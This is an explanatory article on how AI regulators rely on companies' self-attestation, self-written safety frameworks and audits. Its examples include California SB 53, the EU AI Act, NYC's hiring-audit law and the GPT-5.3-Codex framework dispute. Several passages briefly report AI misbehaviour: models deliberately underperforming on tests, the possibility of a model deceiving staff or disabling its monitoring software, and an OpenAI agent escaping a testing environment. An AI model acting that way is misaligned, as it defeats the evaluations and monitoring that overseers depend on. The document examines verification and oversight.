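# Self-attestation, scheduled audits and post-incident investigation in AI regulation: why verification depends on the audited company

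## What verifying compliance means, and who does it

Governments have begun to write rules for companies that build artificial intelligence, and they check compliance with most of those rules by asking the companies. A developer may declare that its product conforms, publish its own safety policy, host an audit whose date it knows in advance, or report an accident and explain what went wrong. In each case, the regulator gets most of its information from the company it regulates. Any regime that works this way can be called trust-based compliance.

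California, New York and Illinois have each recently passed a law for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York took its thresholds from California. Illinois uses the same ones. The laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They mainly target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

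### Rule, compliance, verification

Rules, compliance and verification are different things, though people often confuse them when they talk about a company "following the law". A rule is a requirement. Compliance is meeting that requirement, whether or not anyone has checked. Verification is using evidence to check whether a claim of compliance is true.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), shows why the distinction matters. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes a framework but quietly ignores it breaks the law, yet its website looks the same as that of a developer that complies. The law also penalizes materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable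 statements made in good faith. It protects employees who come forward, but the duty to publish doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for false statements.

Compliance is also different from safety. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) argues that a regulator should first ask whether compliance would materially reduce the targeted harm at a feasible cost, and whether companies can comply at all. Watermarking is one of its examples. Many proposals would require developers to mark AI-generated output, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably for text. An auditor could carefully verify compliance with such a rule and still learn little about whether it benefits the public.

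### First, second and third parties

Product and quality standards have long classified checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product examines it, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the seller and has no interest in using the product.

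A third party can be a private firm, a charity or a public body. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two bodies found safety problems that developers then fixed. It also describes the usual trade-off, in which a company knows its own systems well but has a reason to think well of them, while outsiders are more credible but often see too little to judge.

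A control described as independent can still be first-party. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists these as internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. All but the external auditor are first-party, including the board committee, which may be independent of the company's managers but is still part of the company.

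### Audit, evaluation and inspection

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Giving a model 100 hacking exercises and counting how many it completes is an evaluation. An evaluation doesn't require a rule to test against, and its result alone doesn't establish whether a system or company complies with one.

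An audit is broader than an evaluation and, unlike an evaluation, ends in a verdict. Under the same paper's definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. An auditor may use evaluations, but a reassuring test result cannot replace an audit. The tested model might fail every hacking exercise while the company keeps a far more capable, unreleased model on a poorly protected server.

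Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. They place the best current practice in AI at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

Inspection is the oldest of these ideas and the least developed in AI. An inspector is normally an official who visits a place under legal authority and looks at what is there. Food hygiene officers, for example, do not need a restaurant's invitation, and where the law lets them arrive without notice, the kitchen has no time to prepare. An auditor, by contrast, usually works under a contract and starts from the company's own claims and records.

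### Five questions to ask of any check

Calling something an independent audit settles less than it seems to. When developers let outsiders see non-public information, Brundage and colleagues report, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Five questions bring those arrangements into the open:

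1. Who writes the standard? It may be a legislature, a standards body or the company.
2. Who produces the evidence? A verifier can run its own tests and pull its own records, or read what the company hands over.
3. Who sets the time and scope? This covers the date of the check, and also which models, offices and documents are open to it.
4. Who pays the verifier? The money can come from the company, the state, an insurer or a levy on the industry.
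5. Who decides what is published? A damning report that stays in a drawer protects nobody outside the company.

In a hypothetical case under the California law, a large frontier developer about to release a new model states that the model falls below the developer's threshold for dangerous cyber capability.

The company wrote that standard. The statute counts certain cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight as catastrophic risks, but it leaves each developer to set the thresholds for recognising a dangerous model. One company could set its threshold at a model that can find a single unknown flaw in widely used software, and another at a model that can take over a well-defended corporate network without human help at any stage. A model that could do the first but not the second would count as dangerous at one company and not at the other, and both companies would be reporting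 truthfully.

The company's engineers run the tests that produce the evidence, and their choices matter a great deal because the claim is a negative one. A single successful break-in would refute it, but 100 failed attempts may only mean that the testers wrote weak prompts, withheld useful tools or stopped too early. Brundage and colleagues add that a more capable model may deliberately perform below its ability. Outside testers face the same difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

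The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, so its choice of release date determines the testing schedule. It also chooses which version to test. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer writes the framework that describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough.

The company pays testers who are its employees, and it typically pays outside evaluators too. The law requires the developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report to state how far they were involved, but sets no minimum for their involvement.

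The company also largely controls what is published. It must publish a summary of the assessment and its results, but it may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Cyber tests are an obvious candidate for redaction because a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers. An outside reader may see only a paragraph stating that the model is below the threshold.

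So the answer to all five questions is mostly the company. The claim may still be true. The engineers may have been thorough and the threshold sensible, but a reader of the published summary has little way to tell.

Illinois's act would change some of these answers. According to the law firm Cooley, it requires a large developer to retain an independent auditor every year to evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and to give the audit report to the state. The developer would no longer be the only one to examine the evidence and read the findings, but it would still define its own cyber threshold.

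### The main regimes

Six regimes come up repeatedly in discussions of AI compliance. Two of them, the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144, reach well beyond frontier developers. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants.

| Regime | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Conformity assessment, technical documentation and post-market monitoring for high-risk systems; separate duties for general-purpose models | Providers themselves for many high-risk systems, outside bodies for others; the European Commission for general-purpose models |
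| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | No mandatory auditor; a state emergency office receives reports and the Attorney General enforces |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | No mandatory auditor; a new state office receives reports and the Attorney General enforces |
| Illinois AISMA | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor that the developer retains; the Attorney General enforces |
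| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with a public summary | An independent auditor; a city agency enforces |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, internal checks, an external auditor and a board committee | The company's own staff and board, and the external auditor; no public enforcer |

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and the audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

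Like the Illinois act, the accord calls for an outside auditor, but it has no legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He also predicted that the companies would police each other. The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

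### Why regulators began with trust

Companies have most of the knowledge about their models because they train them, run the first tests and see the failures before anyone else. One aim of California's legislature was to use industry expertise. It noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the new law largely made an existing practice mandatory, which was a practical place to start. But in the same findings, the legislature acknowledged that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

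A second reason is that the technology changes quickly. A statute that listed forbidden capabilities in detail could be out of date within a year, while a duty on each company to keep its own thresholds current stays relevant longer. Even the broad definitions in the California law need regular review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier developer. One factor it must weigh is whether anyone other than the developer can verify whether a company meets the definition.

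Public bodies are also short of specialists. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure rules work only if the agency receiving the disclosures has the technical expertise and capacity to identify and verify the information that matters. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments having the necessary skill and agility. After the signing of the accord, Trump said that the models are "very complex" and that it is very hard for somebody to come and get into them, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

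These constraints are real, though a government can ease the shortage of specialists by hiring. They don't fully explain the current laws, because legislators also made choices. California's act declares that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the phrase. New York's bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law. Illinois enacted its own auditor requirement in July 2026, less than four months after New York's governor signed the final text.

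## Self-attestation: the company declares that it complies

The simplest way for a regulator to rely on a company is to accept its word. In self-attestation, a company formally states that it meets a rule, and the statement takes effect before anyone outside the company has checked it. Income tax often works like this. The tax office accepts the figures on a return and may examine them later. How honestly people report depends partly on how likely they think an examination is.

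### Internal control in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls its form of self-attestation "conformity assessment based on internal control". It applies to many high-risk systems, which the Act singles out because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III lists some of these by use, including software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses creditworthiness or helps police, border officials and judges. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts.

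Annex III has eight points, and providers of systems under points 2 to 8 use internal control. Point 1 covers biometric systems such as remote facial recognition. Their providers may use internal control only if they have followed official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor designated for the purpose. AI in regulated products follows the procedure that the product's own law requires. Where that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also followed official standards covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

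A company first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. The Act exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. To claim the exemption, the company must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and enter the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, reduced the information required in that entry. A national authority can ask to see the reasoning. If it disagrees, it can treat the system as high-risk and order the company to comply, under *Article 80*.

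Suppose a company sells the ranking tool and accepts that it is high-risk. *Annex VI* then requires three checks, all by the company:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and so on, complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, which cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.
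3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

Self-attestation relies mostly on documentation that the company writes. The Act requires providers to draw it up "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance, so the company judges its product on a file written to show that the product complies. If the developers tested the ranking tool only on applications from university graduates, a careful reviewer may notice the gap when the file records it, but if the file merely describes the testing as satisfactory, none of the three checks requires anyone to run the tests again.

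The company then signs a declaration of conformity that identifies the system. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the company to keep the declaration available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The company also registers the system and applies the CE mark, the European sign that a product meets the relevant rules. The technical file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

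No authority reviews the work before the tool goes on sale. Afterwards, a national authority can evaluate a system that appears to present a risk and can require its correction, withdrawal or recall, as the European Commission's *Article 79* explains. In practice, the authority needs a prompt, such as a complaint, an accident or a news story. The European Commission can also move systems under points 2 to 8 from self-assessment to outside assessment, according to *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

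No one will be able to judge for some time how well internal control prevents harm. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement will have effects well after those dates, because the duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling new copies of the same model for years without a declaration. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change.

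### When a breach pays

A company that signs its own declaration may find a false one cheaper than an honest one. Economists have a simple condition for when a company that cares only about money will comply:

*g* < *p* × *F*

Here *g* is the company's gain from the breach, *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, and *F* is the penalty.

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), caps the civil penalty *F* at $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. The same cap applies whether a large developer lies about following its published framework or fails to follow it. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is at most 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $100,000, so a developer can expect to profit from a breach worth more than that.

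The maximum fine of $1 million is very little money for these companies. Even a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Better detection would help only up to a point, because even a company certain of being caught would profit from a breach that earned it more than $1 million, as releasing a model a month early easily could. The Attorney General might count several violations in one course of conduct, and the statute does not specify how to count them. But at a 10% chance of detection, it would take 200 violations at the maximum fine for the expected fines to cancel a gain of $20 million.

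Fines are not the only cost of a breach. Let *R* be the business a company loses when the public learns of the breach. Let *D* be the damages it pays if the breach injures people and they win in court, and *q* the chance of that happening. The condition becomes:

*g* < *p* × (*F* + *R*) + *q* × *D*

Suppose exposure would cost the company $300 million in lost contracts, and there is a 1% chance that it will have to pay $1 billion in damages. These figures are invented to show the proportions. The right-hand side is now 0.1 × $301 million plus 0.01 × $1 billion, or $40.1 million. The fine contributes only $100,000 of that, so in this example nearly all the deterrence comes from customers and courts.

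Neither customers nor lawsuits are a dependable deterrent. Customers can react only to what they learn, and California exempts incident reports and employees' reports from its public records law and anonymizes its yearly summaries of both. Injured people who sue have to show that the breach caused their injury. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of a far larger disaster may deter it no more than the prospect of one just large enough to bankrupt it.

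Many companies comply for reasons that the formula leaves out, such as habit, the professional pride of their staff or a wish to stay on good terms with the regulator. Others break rules by mistake. But where money does affect compliance, *p* matters, and under self-attestation it depends on whether anyone outside the company can notice a violation.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a yearly audit of hiring and promotion software for race and sex bias. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its own website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

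This law requires an independent audit, but the employer decides for itself whether the requirement applies. The law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So if two employers buy the same ranking tool, and one makes the score 60% of its decision while the other weighs the score and an interview equally, only the first needs an audit. The second does not have to file anything or explain to anyone why it is exempt. In the EU, a provider that exempts its own system must at least write down its reasons and register the system.

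For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

The search could not establish how many of the employers were breaking the law. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used software that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. An employer with no visible report may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report where nobody can find it, or received the results and decided that publishing them was too risky. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which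 applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but cannot work out how many do not. Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Local Law 144 does not forbid a bad result, but other discrimination laws may, and a published audit could give evidence to someone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that discrimination cases can cost much more. So although the risk of paying for harm gives developers a reason to follow their safety rules, the risk of being sued can discourage employers from complying with Local Law 144.

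The audits that employers do publish are often incomplete. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all the audits that could be found up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among them. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Missing data can make an audit's result misleading. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's selection rate, 40%, divided by the men's, 50%, gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, so the audit leaves them out and still reports 0.8. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected,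 the women's rate was 40 out of 150, or about 27%, and the ratio was 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio was 1.2.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognize that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share falls to 28%. Some employers do publish unfavorable results, since 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

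Some other defects are harder to excuse. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Such an audit does not measure how the software treats real people. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers of an employer's website often could not tell how much of the data came from that employer. Some employers or auditors erased earlier results by posting each new audit over the old one.

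In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

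The sample of companies makes this result more worrying. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, notes that the 32 names came from lists of companies that had already published audits. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits.) These companies had at least tried to comply, yet state auditors still had doubts about the quality of their audits, the independence of their auditors, their data and methods, and how they had posted the results. The review could not catch an employer that had wrongly decided the law did not apply to it.

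The department relied mainly on complaints, many of which never reached it. When state auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls failed to reach the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *p*, the chance of detection. Suppose one breach in ten leads someone to phone the city, a quarter of those calls reach the department, and the department recognizes one problem in 17. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1/17, or about 0.15%. With the maximum yearly fine of $547,500, the expected penalty is about $800, almost certainly less than the price of an audit. The one in ten is a guess, and the other numbers come from small samples, so the true chance could be several times higher, but it would still be low.

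Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's audit, as Timko and Schmidt summarize it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were common.

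### Signing for the regulator: the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, company employees sometimes certify their employer's work on the regulator's behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the agency has long delegated part of this work. At Boeing, a unit of employees paid by the company made certain findings for the FAA. When one of them approved a safety analysis within the unit's authority, the approval counted as the FAA's.

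The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In its final report in 2020, the US House Transportation Committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency.

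When a Boeing employee made a delegated finding and no FAA engineer reviewed it, the finding was in effect self-attestation, because nobody outside Boeing checked the claim before it took effect. The certification as a whole was not self-attestation, since the FAA issued the certificate in its own name and examined parts of the design itself. Whose name is on the document still matters, because a company that signs an EU declaration openly vouches for its own product, while an airline or passenger who sees an FAA approval may assume that the FAA did the checking.

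Even without delegation, the FAA would have depended on Boeing for information. The agency's own staff decided how much training pilots would need for the new aircraft, and they relied on Boeing's account of MCAS to do it. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

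Delegation also has a reasonable defence. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them, and flying became far safer during the decades when the agency delegated work to manufacturers. Congress kept the system after the crashes but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law bars companies from interfering with their work.

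### When a company's word is enough

The strongest reason to accept a company's own declaration is that a good outside check may not be available. Europe's notified bodies may not have the capacity to assess every high-risk system, and a queue would hold up harmless products along with dangerous ones. A small company might pay more for the assessment than its product earns. If a vendor significantly revises its ranking tool every few months, an outside assessor could still be checking one version when the next is ready.

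Immature standards somewhat strengthen the argument for self-attestation. An outside assessor with no agreed way to measure adequate human oversight, for example, has to invent one, and two assessors may reach opposite verdicts on the same product. But a company checking its own product has no agreed test either. The EU postponed the duties that companies check themselves as well as those that need an outside assessor.

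Self-attestation also protects trade secrets, since source code and training data stay inside the company until an authority has a reason to ask for them. A signed declaration is useful even if nobody reads it at the time, because it commits the company to a specific claim that an authority can later compare with the facts.

European law has long let manufacturers of many ordinary products, including most toys, declare that their own products comply if they follow official standards. Toys suit this approach unusually well. An inspector can buy one in a shop without the manufacturer's knowledge and have a laboratory check whether the lead in its paint exceeds a fixed limit. It is usually obvious whether something is a toy. If the declaration is false, the authorities can recall the product, usually before it has hurt many people.

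Self-attestation works when outsiders can tell who is covered by a rule and the rule is precise enough that a claim of compliance can be plainly false. Someone has to test a sample of the claims without waiting for complaints, and the likely penalty has to exceed the gain from lying. The harm from an undetected false claim should be small enough to repair afterwards.

Local Law 144 fails at the first step because outsiders cannot tell which employers it covers. The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims the law doesn't apply, to explain why. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a related change, under which employers would submit their audits to the enforcing agency for a public archive. Filing alone would not guarantee complete information. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*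 (2026) describes a state audit that criticized the city for relying on its own agencies, which have no profits to protect, to report which AI tools they use.

The EU's internal control procedure has stronger formal requirements, with a register, signed declarations and records kept for ten years. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether national authorities test products on their own initiative once the duties begin. Frontier models are a harder case than hiring software. Outsiders can buy access to a released model and test it, much as an inspector buys a toy, but they cannot do that with a model that the developer uses only internally. A recall also could not undo the kind of harm that the frontier laws are meant to prevent.

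## Safety policies that the company writes for itself

A company that signs an EU declaration judges its product against requirements that a legislature wrote. The frontier AI laws leave more to the company. In California, a large frontier developer writes its own safety framework and is then legally bound to follow it.

### How a policy becomes a legal duty

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how it manages the risks of using a model inside the company. The law requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject but does not prescribe what that approach should be.

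A company that breaks its framework violates the law even if nobody is harmed, and only the state's Attorney General can sue over it. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to make its promises vague. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that completes more than half of 20 named hacking exercises, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with significant hacking ability. The law accepts both promises. Anyone who can run the exercises could tell if the first developer broke its promise, but almost nothing the second developer did would clearly break its own.

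The developer can also change its framework. It must review the document every year, and after a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or the justification. Because the 30 days run from the change, the law seems to let a developer loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and tell the public weeks later. A court might disagree, since the developer must also comply with the framework it has published.

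### The European version

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also relies on documents that companies write. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The safety chapter requires a framework much like California's, covering how the company assesses and limits severe risks, and a model report that applies the framework to one model. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's remaining risks acceptable and what could invalidate that conclusion.

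California's law and the European code differ mainly in who reads the documents. California's developers publish theirs, with redactions, and no official has to review them. Companies that sign the European code send theirs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and may publish only summaries. A European official can examine reasoning that a member of the public in California may never see. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should also test a model, with exceptions, for instance if the company cannot find a qualified one. But the company still defines its own risk levels and decides how much risk is acceptable.

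OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under California law and the public summary of its European one. Under this framework, OpenAI will consider every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

### Having a policy, having a good one, and following it

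A safety framework on a company's website shows only that the company has a policy, though readers may also conclude that the policy is adequate and that the company follows it.

Outsiders can at least read a policy and debate whether it is adequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold in California's law is more than 50 people or $1 billion. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the law but fall below the framework's threshold, although OpenAI adds that its wider safety work covers smaller harms. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's figures.

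The *Preparedness Framework* also leaves OpenAI much discretion. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on an analysis of which actions the document requires, encourages or merely allows.

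Other companies' frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a company follows its policy, because the company holds most of the evidence. California's law also sets no minimum for how protective a framework must be, so a developer that narrowly misses its own demanding target violates the law, even though it could have complied by adopting a lax framework and following it.

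### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The California law had its first public test on February 5, 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish on its own.

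OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes three sets of tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real flaws, and longer attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's thresholds on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking capability was High, but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

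For a model with that rating, the framework requires OpenAI, among other things, to have safeguards against misalignment before it deploys the model widely inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and the safeguards are meant to stop it from, for example, deceiving staff or disabling the software that monitors it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and California law by deploying the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In its view, a model needed the safeguards only if it had both a High cyber rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI had already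 given this interpretation in the system card, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

Both sides can find support in the framework. In the entry for High cyber capability, the risk column describes how hacking skill "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model get around OpenAI's own controls. The requirements column does not mention autonomy, though it states other conditions, such as "large-scale". Elsewhere, the framework requires a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cyber requirement adds very little.

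The critics have the better reading, but OpenAI's is not absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. But ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating and qualified this with "probably".

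The two readings differ in what OpenAI had to demonstrate. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model was safe because it lacked autonomy, which is one of the arguments the framework allows. But it would have had to make that argument in a safeguards report, with evidence of how well its protections worked and how much risk remained, for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. On OpenAI's reading, its belief that the model lacked autonomy meant that it did not need the report. OpenAI admits in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which did not operate in real time, would not have been adequate for such a report.

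OpenAI had little evidence about the model's autonomy because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access to the model, saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work, and OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The framework's standard is the ability to carry out a serious attack undirected, and a model can improve a great deal without meeting it. Still, OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked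 long-range autonomy even though it could not reliably measure it.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a different model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that its existing proxy tests had missed. Staff noticed because they were using the model on a small scale and monitoring it.

In the February dispute, OpenAI wrote the standard, interpreted an unclear part of it, chose the tests, judged the results and announced that it had complied. California's law assigns none of these steps to an outsider unless the Attorney General goes to court.

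### After the dispute

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had acted on the allegation. Attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI in August, but the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) concerned a later incident, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment.

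In a lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex, the law's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required and how far to trust the company's account of what it had meant, which are questions the statute leaves open.

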